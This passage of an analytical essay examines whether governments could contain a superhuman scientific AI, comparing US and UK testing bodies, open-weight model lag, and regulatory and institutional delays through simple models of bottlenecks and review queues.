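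Trump has been less hands-off in practice than in his speeches. In the same week that he rejected guardrails, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He has since put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks this appointment and that of the Pentagon's chief technology officer show that the administration treats model safety as a security matter requiring executive discretion and secrecy. Trump's promise never to stifle AI probably applies to the industry as a whole, so he could still act suddenly against a single model or a company he dislikes.

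### What officials can see

To contain a superhuman scientific AI, a government would first have to know that it existed. A developer could use the system only internally for months, publishing proofs and filing patents under its employees' names. With no release to announce, the company might never invite officials to test the system.

The US government's main AI testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), relies on voluntary agreements with companies for access to their models, according to the page of that name from NIST, the standards institute that houses it. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until the autumn of 2026. The think tank IFP describes a large gap between what companies and officials know about the companies' models. Competition keeps much of the knowledge secret, and the briefings that policymakers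 receive are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Even weeks after the limited release of Mythos, the agency that defends critical infrastructure from hackers still had no access to it.

A company could hide its system's abilities more easily than the system's existence. The company would need large data centres and many employees, some of whom might talk. Companies that sell shares also have to tell investors about major developments, as Anthropic did in its securities filing. Officials would probably learn that a company had a powerful system, but they might not learn for some time that the system was brilliant at virology, for example.

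### How much testing governments can do

CAISI's budget is very small for its task. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A government loan raises the total to about $15 million. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan, and $26 million for a minimal version.

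The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, its parent ministry. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, which suggests that the American centre employs a few dozen people. Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times CAISSI's $10 million, and Transformer at almost six times the $15 million, so both imply roughly $80–90 million a year. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) calls the institute's testing team the biggest in any government-backed AI body.

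CAISI has also lost people and independence. In April the White House removed one director four days into his tenure, and his replacement resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. In October it was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Some people think the move could bring the centre more influence and money, while others fear it will politicise the centre's findings.

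More money would not solve every problem. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in industry. The methods for testing AI are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers who tested AI agents on unpublished papers, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Missing such mistakes would matter more in a system that runs thousands of experiments before it reports a finding.

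These figures are weaker evidence of government failure than they appear. IFP notes that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet, so a frightened Congress could provide it in a single vote. CAISI also leads only unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency sets the threshold for covered frontier models, and outsiders can't measure how much AI work its technical staff do.

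The blocking of Mythos and Fable also shows that a government can restrict AI models without understanding them well. CAISSI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the centre was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations had little influence. The Commerce Department blocked the models anyway. Only a few firms have enough computing power to build and run frontier models, and a government with jurisdiction over them can give them orders whether or not its scientists have finished their tests. Britain has a stronger testing body but much less power over the American companies whose models it tests. Poor testing is therefore unlikely to prevent containment in the United States. It is more likely to lead officials to restrict a harmless system or approve a dangerous one.

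### Rules that take longer than models

Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI soon after returning to office in January 2025, but took more than 16 months to issue a more detailed order of his own. Congress has been slower. In the summer of 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish CAISSI in law and give it $20 million a year, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need about $100 million. He also drafted a broader bill with Lori Trahan to license independent auditors of AI models, but it stalled before anyone introduced it.

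A rule that takes 16 months to write will be several model generations out of date when it takes effect. This is a serious problem for rules that name particular tests or capabilities. It matters less if a law already gives officials a general power to use at their discretion, because they could act against a new model within days instead of waiting for new legislation.

### What a ban on one model would achieve

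Open-weight models are the most serious obstacle to containment. Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Suppose that on 1 January the US government bans the best closed model in the world, and that nobody has stolen its weights. Anyone can already download a model about as good as the best closed models of four months earlier. If that lag holds, anyone will be able to download a match for the banned model by about 1 May. A year-long ban would therefore withhold the capability for about four months. For the other eight, it would stop the company's law-abiding customers from using its model while anyone, including foreign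 governments and criminals, could download an equivalent. If another company sells a closed model of similar strength, the ban may achieve almost nothing even in January.

The answer depends on the length of the lag, and four months is only an average on one index. On hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning that used photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Its data are imperfect, and some of the difference may arise because outside companies that host open models run them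 badly. If the true lag is eight months, the ban in the example works until September.

The lag is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, equalling a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. A ban on Fable 5 that month would have withheld abilities that no open model yet had.

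It isn't clear whether the lag is growing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general lag had widened slightly since October 2025, but the AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

Open models may take longer to match a superhuman scientific AI than they take to match today's leading models. Its developer could use it to build the next model faster, while open developers would still have weaker tools. Some developers also train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, but they couldn't do this if a ban kept outsiders from querying the system. Once a matching model could be downloaded, a laboratory with one server could ask it about a molecule, but running a million copies would take data centres that governments can find and regulate.

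Even four months can be useful if the right people have access. Software companies could use a restricted model to find and repair flaws in their products before attackers had a comparable one, which is roughly the reasoning behind Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. The 30 days of early government access in Executive Order 14409 would take up a quarter of a four-month lag. Four months is too short for other dangers. Banks would struggle to replace a broken form of encryption in that time, and few vaccines could go from design to mass production that quickly. In those cases a ban on one closed model would have to come with limits on open-weight releases, including those by foreign developers whom the US government can't command.

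### What would count against this view

The forecast that governments will choose to hold back would look wrong if a government kept restricting a leading domestic model after the drawbacks had become obvious, such as falling share prices or a foreign rival catching up. The American restrictions of June 2026 were temporary, so they don't settle the matter. A law requiring a licence to train or run the most capable models would be stronger evidence against the forecast, because it would be harder for a legislature to repeal than an order would be for a president to reverse.

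The forecast that governments will try and fail would be weaker if officials discovered and restricted a system that its developer was using only in-house, or if a restricted capability was still out of everyone else's reach a year later. The easiest sign to track is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If that lag grew from four months to two years, a ban on one closed model would give defenders time to replace encryption or develop a vaccine, and most of the argument from open weights would fail.

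## The case that approvals and institutions will set the pace

Even if governments left every AI company alone, testing, permission and adoption might replace discovery as the slow step. Forecasters who expect this disagree widely about how long those steps will take. Amodei expects most of a century's progress in medicine within about ten years of powerful AI, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large effects to take decades.

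### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose research on a product takes R years and everything after it (testing, review, manufacture, adoption) takes A years. If AI makes research k times faster, the total time is

T = R/k + A

The example is a hypothetical drug that needs four years of research and eight years for the remaining steps. The last column shows the effect of also halving those eight years.

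| Research speed-up (k) | Total years if A = 8 | Total years if A = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 12 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.04 | 4.04 |
| Unlimited | 8 | 4 |

Unlimited research speed cuts the wait from twelve years to eight, as does halving A without AI. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speed-up saves about four months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. For a mathematical proof, A is close to zero, so making research ten times faster delivers the result almost ten times sooner.

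Better research can also shorten A, although the formula treats R and A as independent. A drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial to prove it works. Better research should reduce failures too. If one candidate in four succeeds, a company that tests one at a time will need four attempts on average, or about 34 years at 8.4 years each (assuming failures take as long as successes). Raising the success rate to one in two would halve that. So a superhuman scientific AI might save more time by choosing better drugs than by finding them faster.

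### Amodei: fast, but with limits

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the extreme forecast that superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the opposite extreme, that it would add very little because data and social factors already limit progress. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. More intelligence does little for a laboratory that is waiting for cells to grow, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes.

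He lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and hardware take their own time and many experiments have to follow one another;
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them;
- intrinsic complexity, because even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can;
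- constraints from humans, including laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments;
- physical laws.

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He reasons that roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of that progress. He thinks talent limits the rate of these discoveries, because the same few people often make several of them and many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. He guesses that with far more talent, such discoveries would come at least ten times as fast, but he doubts they would come a hundred times as fast, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The formula's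 k therefore has a ceiling too, since research itself includes a good deal of waiting.

His forecast also depends on A being small. Amodei agrees that clinical trials involve unnecessary bureaucracy, but he attributes much of their slowness to drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He therefore considers about one year from start to finish realistic for a very effective drug. With A = 1 and k = 10, the wait in the example above falls from 12 years to 1.4.

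The vaccines are a favourable case, however, because governments paid for manufacturing before they knew the results, and the virus was infecting so many people that the trials produced answers quickly. A drug meant to prevent dementia in thirty years' time has neither advantage. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes for biomarkers, measurements that would show early whether a treatment is working. He also expects intelligence to loosen the other limits over time, for instance through new jurisdictions with less bureaucratic trials or laboratory models that replace some animal experiments, though he describes the whole essay as educated guesses.

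In his more recent *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his 2024 definition of powerful AI but uses it to introduce a discussion of risks. The slowdown he called for in September 2026 would delay the start of his 5-to-10-year period but not necessarily lengthen it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: decades of diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the slower forecast in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect a large effect. They separate four things that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows. Each has its own speed limits, so a sudden jump in AI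 capabilities need not suddenly change how people use AI.

Safety slows innovation wherever mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took over two decades because developers could not put large numbers of unreliable cars on the road to gather data. Epic, a health-software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

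Narayanan and Kapoor expect that gaining new scientific knowledge will often require experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policies. They think societies will rightly refuse to let such experiments multiply quickly. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

Adoption can be shallow even when it looks fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users had been using its "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after their release. These figures date quickly, but even if a company can deploy a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, those people will still need time to change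 how they work.

Their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling, because they argue that most of the limits lie outside the AI system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design. They concede in a footnote that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each system builds a better successor. The acceleration METR measured at Anthropic in 2026 is therefore awkward for them, though METR measured AI research, not diffusion. They also consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent, so they would dispute part of the premise of a superhuman scientific AI.

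Kapoor and Narayanan (May 2026) restated the diffusion argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, in a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view of the economy, pointing to average GDP growth and unemployment below 5%, but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan answered that such action has serious drawbacks and that governments should invest in making society more resilient. They blamed "sclerosis in the federal government" for making emergency measures look attractive by comparison.

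### Does the electricity analogy hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electrification, as the economic historian Paul A. David described it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing it until they also rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people.

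The comparison works well for organisations that use AI. A laboratory that receives a thousand good experimental ideas a day, but has the staff and equipment for ten, is much like a factory owner with an electric motor and a building designed for steam. The laboratory would have to reorganise before it gained much.

The comparison with electricity works less well for many of the products of AI research. A new heart pill fits into the existing system, in which doctors prescribe pills and pharmacies stock them. Amodei observes that medicines generally come into use once companies have developed them, however hard they were to develop. A new design for a power plant or a factory would be more like electricity, because its buyers would have to rebuild things around it.

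Factories took 40 years to show the productivity gains from electricity, but households had electric light long before then. We should therefore expect people to start benefiting from a discovery before it changes the economy. Unlike electricity, a superhuman scientific AI might also help a laboratory or hospital plan its own reorganisation, though the staff would still have to agree to the plan.

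*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes the inference that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts will arrive gradually. The objection is sound, since two technologies can spread at the same speed for different reasons and have very different effects. But it doesn't refute the forecast of slow diffusion, which is what matters for the timing of benefits. Electrification is best read as proof that a hugely useful technology can take decades to deliver its benefits, but it can't show that AI will take as long.

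### Cowen's bottlenecks and Jones's weak links

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that the more productive AI becomes, the more human bottlenecks matter. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate at which regulators approve drugs would determine how many reached patients. Even in workplaces without regulators, slow adopters and obstructive colleagues can limit AI's benefits.

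Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, has also carried other people's versions of the idea. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes Amodei's passage on what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) shares the abstract of a paper by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which builds the idea into a model of economic growth.

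Jones calls the bottlenecks "weak links". The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his 1993 model after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Every other part of the shuttle could be excellent and the launch would still fail. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write total output Y as a combination of the output of separate tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on. In its simplest form the formula is

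Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ below one, which makes ρ negative and the tasks poor substitutes. Total output then cannot exceed the output of the scarcest task, even if every other task becomes infinitely productive.

Suppose there are two tasks, discovery and approval, and σ is one half, which makes ρ equal to −1 and reduces the formula to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks start at 2, output is 1. If discovery rises tenfold, to 20, output rises only to about 1.8, and infinite discovery would bring it to 2. This is the delay formula in another form, since it adds up the time each step takes and converts the total into output per year. The example also shows that AI makes reform more valuable. Doubling approval at the start would have raised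 output by 33%, but doubling it after the tenfold rise in discovery raises output by 83%.

Past automation gives the model some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023 if businesses had automated no further tasks, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) relays Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Software is now about 2% of the economy, so on this reasoning unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. In one illustrative calculation, replacing all cognitive labour raises GDP by 19%.

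In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy begins to automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. They describe these numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in which year, a step they themselves call "heroic".

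Critics mostly dispute the assumption about which links stay weak. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' dramatic ones to this disagreement. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The formula can't settle this, because it shows that the scarcest task sets the limit but not whether AI will soon be doing that task too. A system that was superhuman only at science would leave regulators' judgement, trial volunteers' patience and builders' work as scarce as before.

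GDP is also a poor measure of some scientific gains. A cheap cure for Alzheimer's disease could matter enormously to people while adding little to GDP, and Conversable Economist suggests that better health might matter more than faster growth. Jones also thinks slow change can still be large. In slides for a February 2026 talk, he predicted that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

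### When discoveries outnumber reviewers

So far A has been a fixed number of years, which postpones discoveries without limiting how many get through. If every drug needs eight years of testing and there are enough patients, laboratories and officials, a thousand drugs can be tested at once and all be ready after eight years. Amodei relies on this sort of parallel work when he says that delays of about a year are compatible with radical change.

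Limited review capacity is a separate problem. Suppose an agency can review 100 applications a year and receives 90, so it keeps up. If AI then raises the number of applications to 200 a year, the backlog grows by 100 every year without levelling off. An application that arrives after five years waits five years for review. After ten years the wait is ten years, longer than the eight years of testing. In general, if λ applications arrive each year and the agency can review μ, the wait after t years is (λ/μ − 1) × t whenever λ is larger than μ.

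Delays grow sharply even before an agency reaches capacity. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, applications arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others. The average time from filing to decision is 1/(μ − λ) years, where μ is the number of applications the agency can review in a year and λ is the number it receives. An agency that can review 100 applications a year takes about five weeks on average if it receives 90, and a full year if it receives 99. A 10% rise in applications therefore makes the delay ten times as long, with no change in the agency's capacity.

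Shorter reviews or more reviewers would shrink the queue, but a faster biological test would not if the shortage is of officials. Reviewing the most promising applications first would also help. If the agency receives 200 applications a year and reviews the best 100, the queue keeps growing, but it consists mostly of weaker applications, and patients get better drugs than before. That requires somebody to judge quickly which applications are promising, and AI could make this harder by making mediocre applications easier to write. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in AI as Normal Technology that competition in scientific research can turn productivity gains into an arms race with little benefit to society.

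The queue could form outside government, at the laboratories that run the experiments, among investors deciding which trials to pay for, or at hospitals looking for volunteers.

### How much of the delay is bureaucracy?

The critics' complaint that this view blames bureaucracy for everything fits some of its popular versions better than it fits Amodei or Narayanan and Kapoor, who all describe several causes of delay.

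| Source of delay | Example | What might shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Animal experiments take months, and long-term effects in people can take decades to appear | Better laboratory models, biomarkers |
| The state | Legal requirements for trials; air traffic control that still runs on mid-20th-century technology | Reform, more staff, new equipment |
| Firms | Factories laid out for steam; unwritten knowledge; reluctance to share data | Reorganisation, competition |
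| Habit | Workers who keep their routines, patients who distrust a treatment | Training, experience, time |

The same total delay can have very different causes. Suppose that of the eight years after research, nature accounts for four, the state for two, and firms and habit for one each. If research were ten times faster and officials took no time, the drug would still need 6.4 years. If the state accounted for five of the eight years instead, eliminating its delays would cut the total to 3.4 years. Both calculations assume that the delays follow one another. Quicker officials would save less time if the delays overlapped, for example if a company were still raising money while it waited for permission.

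Delay caused by regulation is hard to separate in practice from delay caused by natural processes. When a regulator requires a three-year trial, the law sets its length, but results can appear only as fast as the patients' disease progresses. Regulation adds only the difference between that trial and the one a careful company would have run anyway, and nobody can observe that difference. Epic's sepsis tool shows that companies aren't always careful, so some of the added time would produce information that patients need.

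The causes of delay also vary with who makes the decision. Amodei argues that individuals eventually adopt most health and consumer technologies, and that the technologies society really holds back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. If he is right, habit would delay a heart drug only modestly, but politics could delay a reactor indefinitely. Private decisions can also be slow, though. During electrification, factory owners were free to rebuild whenever they liked and still took decades.

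People who want to misuse a discovery avoid most of these delays. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology. In Jones's model (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026), weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking a single link, such as the financial system's software, can do enormous damage. A government could therefore face the dangers of a superhuman scientific AI years before its voters saw many of the cures, and would have a stronger motive to contain the system during those years than afterwards.

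## The case that institutions will speed up or be bypassed

The rules and habits that delay discoveries arose when discoveries came slowly and most were worth fairly little. With a superhuman scientific AI, far more would be lost to the same delays. Some forecasters therefore expect governments to relax the rules, or companies and researchers to find ways around them.

### Why a large gain might defeat the rules

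In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI that can replace most human labour would produce "explosive" growth, which they define as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak within a year. They think regulation could prevent such growth, because developers depend on large data centres and enormous amounts of data. Governments could restrict the biggest training runs, forbid the use of AI in hospitals or courtrooms without adequate human supervision, or use intellectual property law to keep data away from developers. A large and visible AI failure could frighten people into supporting such rules.

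But the potential gain and military rivalry both give governments strong reasons to allow AI. Restrictions on training would also become harder to enforce as training got cheaper. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months, and that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years. If both trends continued, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $2.5 million to $19 million in five years. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects, which would eventually require very intrusive surveillance. However, the algorithm estimates come from computer vision and may not apply to a superhuman scientific AI.

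Their main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself. It banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and workers from the 1780s to the 1840s, when Parliament gave up and repealed the policies. This is good evidence about export controls but weaker evidence about drug trials or reactor licences, because Britain was trying to keep the machines from foreigners, not to restrict their use in its own factories.

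Erdil and Besiroglu think it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth, by which they mean a probability of 10% to 33%. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33% to 66%, assuming that AI able to do most jobs arrives. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic impact. Because a twenty-year ban followed by a boom would still fit their forecast, it is little help in estimating how long people would wait for a particular discovery.

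They also calculate what happens if people keep some tasks for themselves, using the same kind of formula as Jones and Tonetti. Let f be the share of tasks that AI is unable or not allowed to do, and suppose AI supplies practically unlimited work on the rest. If the people AI replaces move to the tasks still done by humans, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ). With ρ = −1, as in the earlier example of discovery and approval, that factor is 1/f². If nobody moves, it is only 1/f.

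| Share of tasks reserved for people | Rise in output if people move | Rise in output if nobody moves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold |

On these assumptions, a country could keep AI out of its courts and hospitals and still become vastly richer. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others, partly because AI's work won't be unlimited. The argument also applies poorly to delays that consist of waiting. A thousand retrained accountants could clear a backlog of forms, but they couldn't finish a three-year trial in one year.

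### Institutions that cannot cope

Samuel Hammond expects institutions to give way because AI will overwhelm them, whether or not anyone decides to reform them. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, he predicts that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press, which led to civil wars and uprisings before it helped to create the modern nation-state. He argues that institutions depend on transaction costs, the time and money people spend on bargaining and coordinating. For example, a planning office can hear every objection to a new building because writing one takes an evening, but it may receive a hundred thousand if AI writes them in seconds.

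The blog New Savanna (2023) quotes an argument that AI will spread through the private sector much faster than through government, weakening liberal governments relative to everyone else. Private groups might then provide order and public services themselves. The same passage includes a warning that governments would be tempted to respond with a totalitarian crackdown once they saw AI as a threat to their sovereignty. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) treats both outcomes as dangers, calling them the "absent Leviathan" and the "despotic Leviathan".

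Hammond's argument is a better reason to expect disorder than quick approvals. If an agency can't keep up with applications and the law still forbids selling a drug without its approval, the drug arrives later. The printing press is also a poor guide to timing, since nearly two centuries passed between Gutenberg's press and the English Civil War. Hammond wrote in 2023, in the first part of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan*, that the power of the US presidency had reached its lowest point, but in 2026 the administration blocked two leading AI models without a new law.

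### Larger prizes buy exemptions

Governments sometimes relax their rules when delay does enough harm, as the United States did for Covid vaccines with Operation Warp Speed. Some are now doing the same for AI infrastructure. In August 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, urged officials to speed up AI-related projects by cutting regulation and handling administrative steps in parallel, according to The Korea Times' *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of AI-related investment projects* (2026). His government plans a law to create special zones for semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI", which includes robots. Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have pledged 800 trillion won for the chip cluster alone, and Lee ordered officials to transfer the functions of a military airport by 2028 to support it.

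Parallel approvals can save a lot of time without weakening any requirement. If a factory needs four permits and each takes nine months, it waits three years if officials handle them one after another, but nine months if they handle them at the same time.

American proposals go further. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* calls for "Special Compute Zones" on federal land, where companies could quickly build AI clusters using at least five gigawatts of power. It argues that energy and computing are urgent enough to justify national-security exemptions and emergency powers. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* objects that such zones lack accountability to the community and rarely benefit residents.

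These exemptions would help companies build AI systems, but they wouldn't bring the systems' discoveries to market any sooner. A chipmaker knows what a delay costs it and can threaten to build elsewhere, whereas patients can't lobby for a drug that nobody has discovered yet. We should therefore expect exemptions for data centres and power supplies well before any for medicines, unless there is an emergency or a company already has a spectacular drug.

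### AI does the paperwork

AI could help companies write applications and help officials read them, but faster writing alone would make the queues longer. The agency in the earlier example can review 100 applications a year, receives 90 and takes about five weeks on average. If AI doubles both capacity and applications, the average falls to about two and a half weeks. If applications double to 180 but capacity rises only to 150, the backlog grows by 30 a year, and an application that arrives after five years waits a year for review.

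Companies can adopt a new drafting tool whenever they like, whereas an agency may need a budget, a procurement contract and legal permission to rely on a machine's judgment. Applications could therefore increase before agencies are able to review them faster. A rule requiring human supervision of AI, like the one Erdil and Besiroglu describe for hospitals, would have a similar effect if lawmakers applied it to regulators.

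Mathematics already has something close to an automated reviewer in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It said its model needed about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But Lean can check a proof because everything relevant is in the text. A drug reviewer also has to decide whether the trial data were reported honestly and whether the benefits justify the side effects.

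### Activity moves to permissive places

Companies that find the rules too strict may go elsewhere, and some governments are trying to attract them. Oman established an AI zone in Muscat by royal decree in 2026, offering incentives, exemptions and more flexible regulation, according to the Oman Observer's *Oman's artificial intelligence (AI) zone in a nutshell*. Utah grants individual companies waivers to try out AI applications. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* recommends that such schemes move towards waivers tied to performance benchmarks. It also discusses special economic zones or "Freedom Cities", which would waive many existing regulations within a designated area. The threat of losing investment may be enough to make a strict government reconsider, even if not all companies move.

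AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that countries that flout international rules or norms don't usually attract innovation, although they can easily copy a technology once it exists elsewhere. A superhuman scientific AI might weaken this argument, since a small country could rent an AI system instead of persuading thousands of scientists to move there. But the country would then depend on the government that controls the system, and the United States showed in June 2026 that it was willing to restrict foreign access.

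Moving abroad also helps some products more than others. A company can run drug trials abroad, but it still needs approval in every country where it wants to sell the drug. A reactor in Oman can't supply electricity to Ohio. Software and proofs cross borders easily, but the people who produce them usually have no need to move.

### Discoveries that need no permission

Researchers can build on a new theorem or algorithm the day it is published. In May 2026 OpenAI shared an AI-generated disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. By August the result had already inspired further work, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

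OpenAI carried out a much larger test on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts on GitHub, grouped into 372 families of results. An unreleased model had produced them after OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science.

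News reports of the release mention no government review. The nearest thing to a gatekeeper was an independent panel of mathematicians, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. It had urged AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose their models, prompts and computing, and avoid turning breakthroughs into marketing, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The panel had no power to enforce this, and OpenAI didn't release the prompts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI published the new manuscripts even though more than 8,000 mathematicians had signed a statement criticising the hasty Navier–Stokes announcement in September.

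AI research has similar freedom, at least inside a company. Officials can delay the release of a finished model, but Anthropic and OpenAI don't ordinarily need approval to use it in developing the next one. Improving the AI this way can also make it better at choosing drugs or designing reactors, even if those products still need approval.

It is harder to say how much of a superhuman scientific AI's value would escape regulation altogether. Software is only about 2% of the US economy, according to the figure Jones uses. A new algorithm could be worth far more than software's share of GDP suggests if it sped up research everywhere, but most of the benefits people hope for, such as cures and cheap energy, eventually require a physical product.

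### What slowed the 722 manuscripts

The first problem was errors in the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One had a wrong sign that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts are a small share of the 722, but they include only those in which someone had found errors by then.

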